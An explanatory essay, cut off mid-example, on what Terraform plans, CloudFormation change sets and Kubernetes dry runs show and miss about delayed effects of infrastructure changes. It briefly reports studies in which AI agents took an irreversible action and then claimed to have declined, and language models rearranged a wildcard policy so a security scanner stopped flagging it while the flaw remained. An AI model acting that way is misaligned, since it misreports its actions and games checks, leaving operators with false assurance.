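# What dry runs, plan diffs and dependency graphs reveal about delayed effects

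## What a preview is and why some effects arrive late

A preview is any output that a tool produces before changing a computer system to describe what the change would do. Engineers can request one before they resize a server, alter a database table or delete a batch of files, and so can AI agents, which now issue many of the same commands. Previews are good at catching typing errors and wrong targets, but less good at showing effects that occur after the command has finished.

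A change to log retention is a small example. HashiCorp's Terraform creates and alters cloud infrastructure to match a set of text files. The University of Cambridge's *How to override log retention period for product environments in GCP* uses Terraform to make Google's cloud keep a production system's logs for 90 days instead of the default 30. Suppose an engineer later cuts the 90 to 30. The preview correctly shows a single change, `retention_days` going from 90 to 30. The engineer approves it, the command reports success, and logs between 31 and 90 days old no longer appear in searches. Google Cloud's *Configure log buckets* says that these logs can be recovered by lengthening the retention period again within a 7-day grace period, after which they are gone. If the engineer sets the number back to 90 on day ten, the preview shows the original change in reverse, but the logs don't come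 back, because the longer retention period applies only from then on. The engineer may learn this months later, when a security team tries to trace an intrusion.

KPMG, the accounting firm, had a much larger accident with a retention setting in 2020, when it erased the personal chats of 145,000 Microsoft Teams users. Office 365 IT Pros' *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (2020) reconstructs the likely cause, without direct knowledge of the case. An administrator meant to exclude one user from a retention policy and instead applied the policy to everyone. One background process then deleted the chat records from users' mailboxes, a second copied those deletions to Teams, and Teams removed the messages from its own database and from people's screens. Microsoft offered no interface for restoring the messages as chats. The mistake was as much about scope as delay, so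 a preview showing how many people the new policy covered would probably have stopped it without any forecasting.

### Dry runs, plan diffs and dependency graphs

A dry run puts a command through some or all of its real processing without saving the result, which shows whether the command would be accepted. How much of the processing it includes varies widely. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, includes nearly all of it. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the request, passes it through admission control (plug-in checks that can reject or rewrite a request) and returns the finished object without storing it.

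The option described in AWS's *dryRun*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, is at the other end. It checks whether the caller has permission for the operation, without making the request. It returns an error either way: `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. A caller who has permission could still see the real command fail for another reason, such as a bad parameter. The version for encryption keys, described in AWS's *Testing your permissions*, also checks that the parameters are written correctly, and passing it means that the real request would succeed. Neither version shows the engineer what would happen after that.

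Some commands have no dry run. PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has a switch called `-WhatIf` that lists the actions a command would take, but Microsoft warns that it works only if the command's author built it in. A dry run can also have effects of its own. AWS bills a dry run of an encryption-key operation as a normal request and counts it against the caller's quota. Kubernetes refuses a dry run unless every dynamic admission plug-in involved has declared that it will cause no side effects.

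A plan diff is a computed list of the differences between a system's present state and the state a change would produce. The best-known case is `terraform plan`, which produced the one-line preview in the log example. CloudFormation, AWS's own tool for building infrastructure from text files called templates, has a similar feature. An engineer submits an edited template and receives a change set. According to AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*, this lists the resources that the tool would add, modify or delete, with the properties of each before and after.

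In a dependency graph, the nodes are services, tables or resources, and the arrows show which rely on which. An engineer can query the graph to find everything that relies on a given node, directly or indirectly. For example, if a dashboard reads a summary table that a nightly job builds from raw orders, the dashboard relies on the orders even though no arrow joins the two directly. Following the arrows finds such cases quickly, provided the graph includes them. But the graph doesn't describe the change itself, so the query returns the same list whether the engineer means to rename one column of the orders table or drop the whole table. Someone still has to work out which of the dependents would break, and when.

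### Five kinds of delayed effect

A delayed effect is a consequence of a change that appears only after the command has reported success. The delay can be minutes or months. Five kinds matter for judging previews, and they differ in what sets off the damage:

- A *scheduled effect* happens at a fixed time. In BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, a table with an expiration date disappears on that date along with all its data, as Google Cloud's *Manage tables* explains.
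- A *follow-on effect* is the work of another process that reacts to the change. In November 2025 engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites, altered some database permissions, and a job that ran every five minutes turned the new query results into a faulty file and sent it across the network.
- A *dormant effect* waits for a condition, such as a restart or an unusual input. Google added faulty code to its Service Control system on 29 May 2025, and by the company's own account, which Willison (2025) quotes, nothing exercised the failing path until a policy change on 12 June.
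- An *accumulating effect* builds up until it crosses a threshold, as when an engineer switches on detailed logging and the disk fills three weeks later.
- *Lost recovery* is the removal of a backup or other way back, which people notice only when they need it. S3, Amazon's file storage service, can keep old versions of files as protection against bad overwrites, and a rule in AWS's *Expiring objects* deletes those versions permanently.

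One change can fall into several of these categories. The KPMG deletion was a follow-on effect, and it was much worse because nobody could restore the chats. In the log example, the end of the grace week is a scheduled effect, and for the security team the change is also a case of lost recovery.

### Three questions to put to any preview

A preview depends on which state the tool compares the change with, and that state may be a record of the system instead of the system itself. Suppose an engineer enlarges a server by hand through the web console during an outage. The template still has the old size. CloudFormation's standard change set compares the new template with the last one deployed, so it doesn't show the manual fix, and the next deployment may undo it. In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets (AWS, 2025), where "drift" is the difference that arises when people change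 infrastructure outside the template. These compare the new template, the last-deployed template and the actual infrastructure, so the engineer can see that the deployment would overwrite the fix.

When AWS creates a change set, which is a preview of a deployment, it checks for syntax errors, name conflicts, exceeded quotas and some other common causes of failure. AWS says the deployment can still fail because of conditions that arise only at run time. The rules that matter most for delayed effects are often those of the service that will act later, and a diff rarely includes them. For example, two settings can both amount to "delete after 30 days" but treat existing data differently. According to Google Cloud, a default table lifetime in BigQuery applies only to new tables. An expiry rule in S3 also applies to existing files, so on the day an engineer adds it, AWS queues for removal every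 matching file that is already more than 30 days old. A diff would show a new setting and a number in both cases. To distinguish them, a preview would have to apply the provider's expiry logic to the list of stored files and report how many fall under it.

Permissions can mislead in a similar way. A bucket policy (the access rules for a storage area in S3) that denies every action to every user does not stop an expiry rule from deleting the files inside, though an engineer might expect it to protect them. A dry run that tests only permissions will not show the deletion.

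Most previews end at the point where the system would save the change, and a delayed effect begins after that point. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes such an effect. At 11:05, engineers made database users' implicit access to some underlying tables explicit, which also let those users see descriptions of the tables. A diff of the permissions would have shown this correctly. But a job that ran every five minutes asked the database for a list of columns without specifying which database it meant. It now got duplicates, and it wrote them into a file that Cloudflare's machines use to recognise automated traffic. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software reading it had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed. Customers began to see errors at 11:20 or 11:28 (the post gives both times), at least 15 minutes after the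 permissions change.

To show this, a preview would have had to run the job against the new permissions and then load the resulting file into the traffic software. Both steps are ordinary, but they belong to other programs, which a preview of a permissions change would not normally run.

A preview also describes the system as it was when the engineer ran the preview. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that changes other people make after a plan is created can make the final effect differ from that plan. Once an engineer executes one change set in CloudFormation, the tool discards all the others for the same group of resources, because they no longer apply.

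### What counts as deliberation

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) formalizes this loop. The model produces text, and a surrounding program runs any tool call in that text and adds the tool's output to the model's input (its context) for the next round. A fact about the live system can therefore reach the model only if somebody has put it in the context or a tool call has returned it.

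Deliberation is what the agent does before acting. In the narrow sense, it means reasoning over what is already in the context, using the model's general knowledge from training. In the wide sense, it also includes running read-only queries and previews. For example, reading a plan diff that an engineer pasted into the prompt is narrow deliberation, but if the agent has to decide to run `terraform plan` itself, that is deliberation in the wide sense.

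*AgentAbstain* (2026), an evaluation of whether agents recognise when they should not act, draws a similar distinction. It separates tasks where the instructions and tool descriptions alone reveal the problem from tasks where the agent must discover it through tool calls. Some agents in the evaluation took an irreversible action and then claimed to have declined, which came too late to count as deliberation in either sense.

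There is a decent case for aiming for the wide sense. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends interleaving reasoning with tool calls over one-shot approaches, on the ground that interleaved methods correct themselves more reliably. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies a situation that reasoning cannot settle, in which a tool has carried out an action but the agent receives a timeout or an error. An agent that simply retries may perform the action twice. Checking before any retry whether the intended result was already in place improved reliability with no change to the model.

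Checking commands before running them works well for some mistakes. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a program that inspects shell commands without running them and tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. But a valid command can still have unwanted delayed effects, such as one that cuts log retention from 90 days to 30 or one that adds a 30-day expiry rule to a bucket full of old files.

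For delayed effects, the two senses can lead to different answers about the same change. In the log example, an agent that has only the one-line diff may well recall from training that a shorter retention period deletes old logs, but it cannot tell from the diff whether anybody uses logs older than 30 days. With read-only access, it could look for saved searches and scheduled reports that reach back further, and so identify specific uses that the change might disrupt.

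The difference is greater when the context contains no hint of trouble. Suppose an agent has to store the only copy of a database backup in an S3 bucket, and somebody set a 30-day expiry rule on that bucket a year ago. Neither the task nor the upload command mentions the rule, and the upload will succeed. Reasoning alone gives the agent at most a general suspicion that such rules exist. But S3 returns a stored file's scheduled expiry date to anyone with access who requests its details, so the agent could see an expiry date before uploading by making a single query about another file under the same rule.

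## What terraform plan computes and where it stops

In the log-retention example, `terraform plan` printed one correct line, but the engineer had to work out what would happen to the old logs. Terraform produces that line by comparing its configuration files with the settings it reads from the cloud, then predicting which settings will be in place after the change is applied. It does not calculate what the cloud company's services will later do with those settings.

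### From text files to proposed actions

The configuration is a folder of text files in which each `resource` block describes one thing that should exist, such as a server or a storage bucket. Terraform's *Resource Graph* explains that Terraform builds a dependency graph from these files and walks it to produce the plan. If a server's block refers to a network's block, the graph has an arrow between them and Terraform handles the network first. The graph contains only what the files mention, so it omits a reporting script that connects to the server from somebody's laptop.

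Terraform also has to match each block to a real object. For this it uses the state file, its own record of the resources it manages, which holds their identifiers and their settings as of the last run. The cloud offers no central list that could take its place, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, point out: a program can look up a server's settings only if it already has the server's identifier. If an engineer runs Terraform without the state file, the plan proposes to build everything again. (A missing state file also played a part in the DataTalks.Club deletion, which comes up later among the accidents involving AI agents.)

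The next step is the refresh, in which Terraform calls a plug-in for every resource in the state file. The plug-in reads the resource's current settings through one cloud's programming interface (API). Terraform's developer documentation describes this as a best-effort operation. The plug-in cannot read back write-only settings, and the cloud may have newer features that the installed plug-in cannot request.

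Terraform then compares the refreshed record with the configuration and picks an action for each resource. Terraform's *Planning Behaviors* gives the rules:

- *Create*, if a block has no counterpart in the record.
- *Update*, if both exist and they differ in more than formatting.
- *Delete*, if the record has a resource with no block.
- *Replace*, if an earlier attempt to create the object failed halfway, or if the plug-in reports that the cloud cannot make the change in place.
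- *No-op*, if nothing needs doing.

An engineer never has to write the word "delete" under these rules. Removing ten lines of text is enough.

For each action, the plug-in predicts what the object will look like afterwards, and Terraform prints the differences. According to the developer documentation, this step is meant to predict the "approximate effect" of applying the change. By default, Terraform produces a speculative plan, which is only for reading. With the `-out` option, it saves the plan to a file so that `terraform apply` can carry it out later.

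During the apply, Terraform repeats the prediction with real values where the first run had unknown values, and checks that every value the plan stated is unchanged. HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle* requires plug-ins to apply the diff as prescribed and "do nothing else". Plug-ins built on Terraform's original development kit can break these rules without triggering some of the error messages, but an approved plan is generally reliable about the settings it lists.

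Two options can make a plan less reliable. `-refresh=false` saves time by not checking the current state of the cloud resources, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or wrong. `-target` limits the plan to a chosen resource and whatever it depends on. This leaves out the resources that depend on the chosen one, which are the most likely to break. For example, a plan that targets a network omits the servers on that network.

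### Unknown values, replacements and drift

A plan can't show values that the cloud sets only during the apply. Cloud Posse, a consultancy that publishes Terraform modules, gives the example of creating a server and adding it to a load balancer. The server's network address isn't known beforehand, so the plan prints `(known after apply)`, and the apply may fill in any value of the right type. Most of these values are harmless, such as the creation dates and unique identifiers that HashiCorp's *Schema Behaviors* mentions. A few aren't, such as an expiry date that the cloud service sets and the engineer never wrote, which the later section on dates and thresholds covers.

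Forced replacement is easier to spot. When the plug-in reports that the cloud cannot change a setting on a live object, Terraform deletes the object and creates a new one instead of updating it, and the plan marks the setting with `# forces replacement`. According to HashiCorp, Terraform destroys the old object first unless the configuration sets `create_before_destroy`. Replacing a database can leave an empty new one, but someone reading the plan has a fair chance of catching that. Delayed effects are harder to see. A replacement server may have a new address, and a program outside the configuration that stored the old address fails when it next tries to connect, perhaps at the end of the month.

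Terraform handles drift better than CloudFormation's standard change set. If an engineer has enlarged a server by hand, Terraform's refresh reads the live server, so the plan shows the size going back to the old value. The reviewer still has to recognise that this line undoes a fix. If they mistake it for part of the intended change and approve the plan, the server shrinks, and the lack of capacity may not show until traffic next peaks.

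Other drift never appears in the plan. If the configuration omits a setting and the plug-in allows the cloud to choose it, Terraform keeps the live value. Terraform may also leave out an outside change unless that change could have caused another planned action. A server created by hand has no entry in the state file, so the refresh doesn't detect it.

### A key with a waiting period and a rule with a 30-day limit

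Suppose a company's configuration includes a storage bucket called `exports` and an encryption key from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS):

```hcl
resource "aws_kms_key" "reports" {
  description             = "Encrypts monthly reports"
  deletion_window_in_days = 7
}
```

No other block refers to the key, so on 1 June an engineer removes it as clutter. In the same edit, the engineer adds a rule to keep the bucket from growing:

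```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket_lifecycle_configuration" "exports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.exports.id

  rule {
    id     = "expire-old-exports"
    status = "Enabled"
    filter {}

    expiration {
      days = 30
    }
  }
}
```

With the less interesting lines left out, the plan would look like this:

```
  # aws_kms_key.reports will be destroyed
  # (because aws_kms_key.reports is not in configuration)
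  - resource "aws_kms_key" "reports" {
      - deletion_window_in_days = 7 -> null
      - description = "Encrypts monthly reports" -> null
    }

  # aws_s3_bucket_lifecycle_configuration.exports will be created
  + resource "aws_s3_bucket_lifecycle_configuration" "exports" {
      + id = (known after apply)
      + rule {
          + id     = "expire-old-exports"
          + status = "Enabled"
          + expiration {
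              + days = 30
            }
        }
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Both entries are correct, but the reader has to infer a calendar from them:

| When | What happens | What the plan shows of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Encryption and decryption requests that use the key start to fail | "will be destroyed" |
| 1 June | S3 queues for removal every file already more than 30 days old | `+ days = 30` |
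| Each day from then on | More files reach the age limit and expire | `+ days = 30` |
| At the next restart of a program that uses the key | The program can no longer open its data | Nothing |
| 8 or 9 June | AWS deletes the key, and whatever it protected becomes unreadable for good | `deletion_window_in_days = 7 -> null` |

When Terraform destroys a KMS key, it only schedules its deletion with AWS, although the plan's phrase "will be destroyed" suggests that the key is deleted immediately. According to the AWS provider's documentation, `deletion_window_in_days` sets the time between destroying the resource and deleting the key, from 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. The plan shows that number with a minus sign and an arrow to `null`, which could be misread as removing the waiting period.

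According to AWS, the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer than scheduled, and nobody can use the key for cryptographic operations in the meantime. The waiting period is therefore a useful warning, since programs that need the key begin to fail while the engineer can still cancel the deletion. But the engineer may get no warning, because a KMS key often protects a second key, called a data key, which encrypts the data, and a program that has already unlocked its data key can keep working until it restarts. Nothing will fail during a week in June, either, if the company opens its old reports only for the yearly audit.

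AWS warns that data encrypted under the key becomes unrecoverable after the waiting period, with a few exceptions such as keys that have copies in other regions. Backups encrypted under the same key are lost too, so the scheduled deletion also removes a means of recovery. Restoring the deleted block doesn't help, because the state file no longer has an entry for the old key. Terraform creates a new key, which cannot decrypt the old data, and the plan for that step would show "1 to add".

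Configuration checkers may lead engineers to set a shorter wait before a key is deleted. Datadog's *KMS key with no deletion window* flags keys without an explicit window and suggests 10 days. The stated reason is that a compromised key could otherwise stay exposed for longer. That reason looks weak for AWS, where a key awaiting deletion can't encrypt or decrypt anything, although an attacker with enough permissions could cancel the deletion. A longer window also gives people more time to notice a mistake.

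A plan could easily print "AWS will delete this key on or shortly after 8 June" by adding seven days to today's date. AWS returns the exact deletion date only after the deletion request, in a response reproduced in AWS's *Use ScheduleKeyDeletion*. The calculation wouldn't work for a key with replicas in other regions, because its waiting period begins only once the last replica is gone, as AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* explains. Finding out who still needs the key takes more effort. An engineer or agent could search AWS's audit log for recent decryption requests, though a search of the last three months would miss the yearly audit.

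For the storage rule, the plan can't show how many files will expire. Terraform manages the bucket but not the files inside it, so even a perfect refresh doesn't list them. The plan is the same for an empty bucket and for one that holds ten years of exports. It also doesn't show whether the bucket keeps old versions, because that setting is in another block, which the engineer didn't change. If versioning is on, an expiring file leaves a recoverable version behind, but if it has never been on, the file is gone.

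### A change that the plan left out

In the key example, an expert could infer the damage from a line in the plan, but a case from April 2021 had no such line. Bartosz Dopke had used Terraform to create a storage volume on Azure NetApp Files, Microsoft's hosted file storage. The plug-in had no setting for snapshot policies, which schedule automatic copies of a volume, so Dopke attached one by hand in Azure's web portal. Later he used Terraform to edit the volume's export rules, which control who may connect to it. The plan showed only the change to the export rules, but applying it also removed the snapshot policy.

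Clark (2021), replying to Dopke in an online discussion group, suggested that the snapshot policy was removed because Azure presumably handles both settings through one API call. Terraform would have left the policy out when it sent the new export rules, because the plug-in had no field for it, and Azure would have treated the omission as an instruction to remove it. Clark inferred this from the symptoms, which it fits well, but neither Microsoft nor the plug-in's developers confirmed it in the exchange. Clark expected every later apply that touched the volume to have the same effect until the plug-in supported the setting.

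The plug-in may well have followed the rule to apply the diff and do nothing else, at least for the fields it has. Terraform checks that stated values come out as planned, but only for settings that the plug-in has fields for. The refresh has the same limit, so a new plan the next day would report no changes. `terraform plan` can also return an exit code for scripts, with 0 for no differences and 2 for some, and an automated check that relied on this code would get a 0.

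Users can still read and write files on the volume, but Azure makes no new automatic snapshots. The loss appears when somebody deletes a folder, asks for last night's copy and learns that the snapshots stopped in April. Dopke could have found the problem by listing the volume's snapshot policy before and after the apply, or by trying the same edit on a test volume, but not by reading the plan more carefully.

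### Changes that the plan announces and the apply never makes

Plans can also list changes that the apply doesn't make. HashiCorp documents a case in which the plan lists two updates and the apply makes one. The cause is a data source, a block that looks something up instead of creating it. If an engineer uses `depends_on` to tie the lookup to another resource, and that resource is about to change, Terraform postpones the lookup until the apply. Terraform then shows every value from the lookup as `(known after apply)` and marks the resources that use those values for an update. If the lookup returns the same values as last time, those resources don't need updating.

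This is a cautious error. Terraform can't rule out a change, so it announces one. But the line in the plan looks the same whether the value will change or not:

```
~ string = "some data example" -> (known after apply)
```

A reviewer who sees forty such lines every week, none of which leads to a change, has good reason to stop reading them. But one day a line of the same form may be a real change, or the destruction of a key may be listed among them. HashiCorp advises removing `depends_on` from data sources where possible and letting Terraform infer the order from references between blocks. This makes plans shorter and the remaining lines more credible, so it probably improves review more than telling people to pay attention.

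Yang and colleagues found that long plans are a problem for AI agents too. They wanted an agent to update configuration files after engineers had changed the cloud by hand. An ordinary plan treats the outdated files as correct and proposes to undo the engineers' changes, the opposite of what the agent has to do. It also lists many values that can't be known yet. The researchers say this combination poisons the agent's reasoning, and they built a replacement that lists only the drifted resources and where each is defined in the files.

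### Plans that look valid and fail on deployment

A plan can also be complete and still describe something the cloud will reject. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap between what Terraform will plan and what the cloud will accept for Microsoft's Azure. Azure requires, for example, that a virtual machine and its network card be in the same region. Terraform's core has no such rule, so it reports no error when it plans a configuration that puts them in different regions, and the configuration fails when Azure receives the request.

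Their tool, Zodiac, learns such rules from other people's configurations. The researchers collected 26,000 repositories from GitHub, which yielded about 6,000 usable projects covering 52 types of Azure resource. Zodiac searched these projects for patterns that fit 84 templates, such as "if A connects to B, then a setting of A equals a setting of B". It found about 9,800 candidate rules, many of them coincidences.

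Zodiac discarded about 5,600 weak candidate rules using two statistics, confidence and lift. For a rule "if X then Y", confidence is P(Y | X), the share of cases meeting the condition in which the conclusion also holds. Lift is P(Y | X) / P(Y), which compares that share with how common Y is overall. If 95% of all machines are in one region, a rule that predicts that region with 95% confidence has a lift of 1, so its condition doesn't help predict the region. Zodiac also used GPT-4 to look up numerical limits that were missing from the collected projects, such as how many network cards a given machine size allows.

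Zodiac then tested the remaining rules on Azure itself. For each rule, it deployed a small configuration that obeyed the rule. It then used a constraint solver to make the configuration break that rule and, as far as possible, no others, and deployed the altered version. If the first deployment worked and the second failed, the rule passed. After three days, 539 rules had passed. Further tests and a manual review removed 29 as false, leaving 510. One of the false rules required certain machines to name a source image. It had passed because hardly anyone in the data used the option that makes the image unnecessary.

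Of the roughly 4,200 real projects in the testing stage, 85 (about 2%) broke at least one rule. The researchers turned the three most frequently broken rules into GitHub searches and found more than 200 further repositories that broke them. They also found four faulty examples in the Azure plug-in's official documentation, which the plug-in's developers then fixed. Terraform's `validate` command identified a genuine violation in about 4% of the roughly 500 rule-breaking test configurations it was run on.

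Most of these failures are not delayed effects, because the command returns an error. About 75% of the failures occurred when Terraform sent its request to Azure, and another 9% came from checks that the plug-in contained but ran only during deployment. The most relevant to delayed effects are the 2.43% in which the deployment appeared to finish but the result was wrong, typically because one resource had overridden another. For example, Azure allows a subnet (a section of a network) only one route table, so a second table can displace the first without an error. The first plan would not reveal the mismatch, though a later one might.

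Even a failure that produces an explicit error can come long after the mistake. Azure refuses to link two networks whose address ranges overlap, but it lets users create them. A company could build both in January after a plan that showed no errors, and discover the problem in June when it tries to connect them. Azure does not allow most direct changes to a network's address range, so the fix may mean rebuilding both networks and everything inside them. Qiu and colleagues count 36 of their 52 resource types as potentially affected by this rule. Plug-in developers may have adopted some of the rules since 2024, and Zodiac never covered limits that vary by region or customer account.

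### Later work on updates, drift and repairs

Zodiac's tests created infrastructure from scratch, but engineers mostly preview edits to systems already in use. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bug Discovery in Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Updates with LLM Agents*, argue that Terraform and similar platforms handle first deployments well but contain many errors in the logic for adding and removing resources later. Their prototype, TerraFault, uses a language model to guide the search for these errors and found bugs even in simple updates. This suggests that a plan can correctly show what should change even when the code that makes the change is faulty.

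NSync, the system Yang and colleagues built for drift, reads the cloud provider's log of API calls, which Terraform's refresh doesn't use. Every change to a cloud goes through its API, whether it comes from Terraform or the web console, so the log also covers servers that somebody created by hand. NSync works out from the log what people changed and edits the configuration to match. In 372 drift scenarios across five Terraform projects, NSync succeeded at least once in three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. On a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. NSync differs from the plain agent in several ways, so its shorter drift report can't explain the whole difference.

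The study counted a repair as correct if `terraform plan` then reported no differences, apart from newly found resources waiting for Terraform to adopt them. As the NetApp case shows, this test would miss a wrong setting if the plug-in has no field for it. The log could still help, because anyone who searched it before the apply could find an entry for a snapshot policy attached by hand.

A plan can also show a security setting accurately without showing what it permits. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave three language models Terraform files that a scanner had flagged with a security warning and asked for a minimal repair. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed the warning in 80 of 96 cases. Human reviewers then examined the repairs that had also produced a plan comparable with the original. Of 14 such repairs to real-world code, 10 removed the warning but left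 the flaw in place. The other two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same in 9 and 8 of 14 cases.

Nine of the main model's ten bad repairs involved the same scanner rule, which looks for access policies that apply to every resource through the wildcard `*`. The model moved the wildcard to a position the scanner didn't check. The plan could show the rearranged policy in full, but Terraform doesn't work out who can now do what. Such an excessive permission is a dormant effect, since it does no harm until someone misuses it or steals the credentials.

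The rate itself deserves little weight. Fourteen cases give a range of roughly 45% to 88% for the main model, and nearly all of its failures come from one rule. The three models are also well behind those of late 2026. When Alsaid and colleagues added supporting files so that more of the real-world code would produce a plan, the reviewers found no such repairs among 31 cases. All the plans ran with made-up credentials and without contacting a live cloud, so the experiment didn't test what a refresh might have added.

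### CloudFormation, Azure and Pulumi

Other infrastructure tools differ from Terraform mostly in the state they use for comparison. Azure's what-if operation keeps no state file and compares the new template with the live resources, whereas CloudFormation reads the live resources only for a drift-aware change set. Pulumi, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, compares with its own saved record and by default doesn't refresh it first. CloudFormation also checks for some common causes of failure, and Azure can validate a template against its services' requirements. Pulumi relies on plug-ins, many of them adapted from Terraform's, so it can have the same missing fields. All three previews stop before the deployment begins. For the edit of 1 June, each would show a key being removed and a rule containing the number 30, but not the files that S3 is about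 to delete.

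## What kubectl diff and server-side dry run show of a Kubernetes change

An engineer writes a text file, called a manifest, that describes what should exist in a Kubernetes cluster. A manifest for a Deployment, for example, might specify three copies of a web server. The `kubectl` command sends the manifest to the API server, which stores it as an object in a database and reports success before any web server is running. Separate programs called controllers watch the stored objects and then change the cluster to match them, a process known as reconciliation. For this Deployment, controllers create three pods, one for each copy of the server, and other components assign each pod to a machine and start it.

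`terraform apply` usually waits until the cloud has built a server, but `kubectl apply` returns as soon as the API server has stored the request. In *Server-Side Apply in Kubernetes controllers*, Karis logs a request for 8 copies of a program, which the API server answered in 8 milliseconds. The returned object specified 8 copies, but its status still listed 14 running. So even the real command reports only what the API server stored, and its preview can't report more than that.

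### The path of a request

A request to create or change an object goes through six steps:

1. *Authentication and authorization.* The API server establishes who sent the request and whether they have permission.
2. *Defaulting.* It fills in fields that the manifest omits.
3. *Mutating admission.* Plug-ins may rewrite the object, for example to add a container that collects logs.
4. *Validation.* The server checks the result against the rules for that type of object.
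5. *Validating admission.* More plug-ins may reject the object, usually to enforce a company policy.
6. *Storage.* The server writes the object to the database.

A server-side dry run stops after the fifth step. Some values in the object it returns may differ from those in the real run, including generated names, timestamps, network addresses and anything a mutating plug-in sets.

Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request. An AI agent with read-only access therefore can't preview a change to a Deployment. The agent's owners must either give it permission to make the change or have another program run the preview and pass on the output.

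Dry runs are good at catching misspelled field names, though this depends on how the request is sent. By default, `kubectl` asks the server to reject unknown fields. If a program calls the API directly, the server by default drops the field and returns only a warning. If an agent writes `replica: 3` instead of `replicas: 3` in a new Deployment and ignores the warning, it gets one copy instead of three.

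### Two kinds of dry run, and kubectl diff

`kubectl` also has a much weaker dry run, `--dry-run=client`, which prints the object it would send without submitting it to the server's admission and validation steps. `--dry-run=server` submits the request and marks it as a dry run. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, kept the client version as the meaning of a bare `--dry-run` to avoid breaking old scripts, so a person or agent who copies an old example may get the weaker check. Even the client version needs access to the cluster. A user learned this in a Kubernetes bug report, having wanted to check manifests without giving the checking system any cluster credentials.

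`kubectl diff` uses the server version. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-491* (2020), its developers considered four things to compare: the manifest, the manifest as last applied, the live object and the future object. After trying several combinations, they chose live against future, because that pair shows what will change on the cluster. The command works as follows:

1. It fetches the live object.
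2. It sends the change as a dry run, with the live object's version number attached so that an edit by somebody else in between doesn't get into the comparison.
3. It saves both objects as files and runs an ordinary text comparison on them.

*kubectl diff* exits with code 1 when it finds differences, although many commands use that code for errors. It exits with a higher code when it fails.

Unlike Terraform, `kubectl` has no saved plan to carry out later. `kubectl apply` works out the change again from whatever is live at that moment. In an example from LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026), a manifest asks for three copies of a program, and an autoscaler, which adjusts the number of copies to the load, raises it to five. Applying the manifest again drops the number back to three without a warning. A `kubectl diff` just before the apply should show the five becoming three. But if the engineer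 runs the diff early in the morning, when three copies are enough, it will show no change in that number, even if the engineer applies the manifest at noon, when there are five.

Server-side apply, a newer method that is different from server-side dry run, can prevent this. The API server records which tool set each field and returns an error when an apply would overwrite another tool's value. `kubectl apply` still uses the older, client-side method by default. Server-side apply can also unexpectedly reduce the number of copies when someone hands control of that number to an autoscaler. The natural edit is to delete the `replicas` line from the manifest, but in LearnKube's test this left no tool managing the field, and Kubernetes reset it from three to the default of one.

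### Why an undeclared webhook makes a dry run fail

Companies can add their own admission checks as webhooks, services that the API server calls over the network during steps three and five. Some webhooks also make changes elsewhere, such as reserving a network address or adding an entry to an inventory. If a dry run called one of these, the reservation or entry would remain even though the object was never created.

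Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* requires each webhook to declare its side effects in a field called `sideEffects`. `None` means that calling the webhook never changes anything else. `NoneOnDryRun` means that it may, but not when the request is marked as a dry run. If a webhook declares neither, the API server refuses the dry run rather than skip the webhook, because the preview might then show an object that the real request would never produce.

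A single webhook without dry-run support can block previews of everything it covers. *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* (Koski, 2020) reported that a webhook from Juju, Canonical's deployment tool, kept the networking software Istio from finishing its setup. Koski thought that adding dry-run support to the webhook would solve the problem, and Canonical has since released a fix. The API server also can't verify what a webhook declares about its side effects, so a webhook that declares `None` but writes to an inventory will do so during previews too.

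### What controllers do after the preview ends

Knative is an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes. Its *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* says that during a dry run, Knative's controllers don't reconcile, no pods start, and nothing contacts outside systems. A manifest that misspells the name of an image (a packaged program) can therefore pass, and the error appears later, when a machine tries to download the image.

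Some admission checks also happen too late for the preview to show them. When a controller creates a pod, it sends its own request to the API server, and that request goes through all six steps. Suppose a company has a webhook, registered only for pods, that rejects pods without a cost-centre label. The API server doesn't call it for a Deployment, so both the dry run and the real command succeed, but no pods appear because the webhook rejects each one. The same can happen with a memory quota, which applies to pods, not Deployments.

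Custom controllers make the chain longer. Karis wrote a small one that watches objects of a new type, Reconciler, and keeps a matching Deployment. When Karis changed one field of a Reconciler object to 2, the controller changed the Deployment from one copy to two. The Deployment's own controllers would then have to start another pod. `kubectl diff` on the first edit would show only the changed number in the Reconciler object, not the change to the Deployment. To show more, the preview would have to run the controller's code on an object that doesn't exist yet. That would be feasible for Karis's controller, which computes a Deployment from a few fields, but much harder for one that orders a database from a cloud company and waits for a response.

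### Lowering a memory limit

LearnKube's example Deployment reserves 128Mi (mebibytes) of memory for each container and sets a limit of 256Mi. Suppose an engineer looks at it on a quiet afternoon, sees each container using about 120Mi, and lowers the limit to 160Mi to save money. Apart from a counter that goes up with every edit, `kubectl diff` shows this:

```
         resources:
           limits:
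             cpu: 200m
-            memory: 256Mi
+            memory: 160Mi
```

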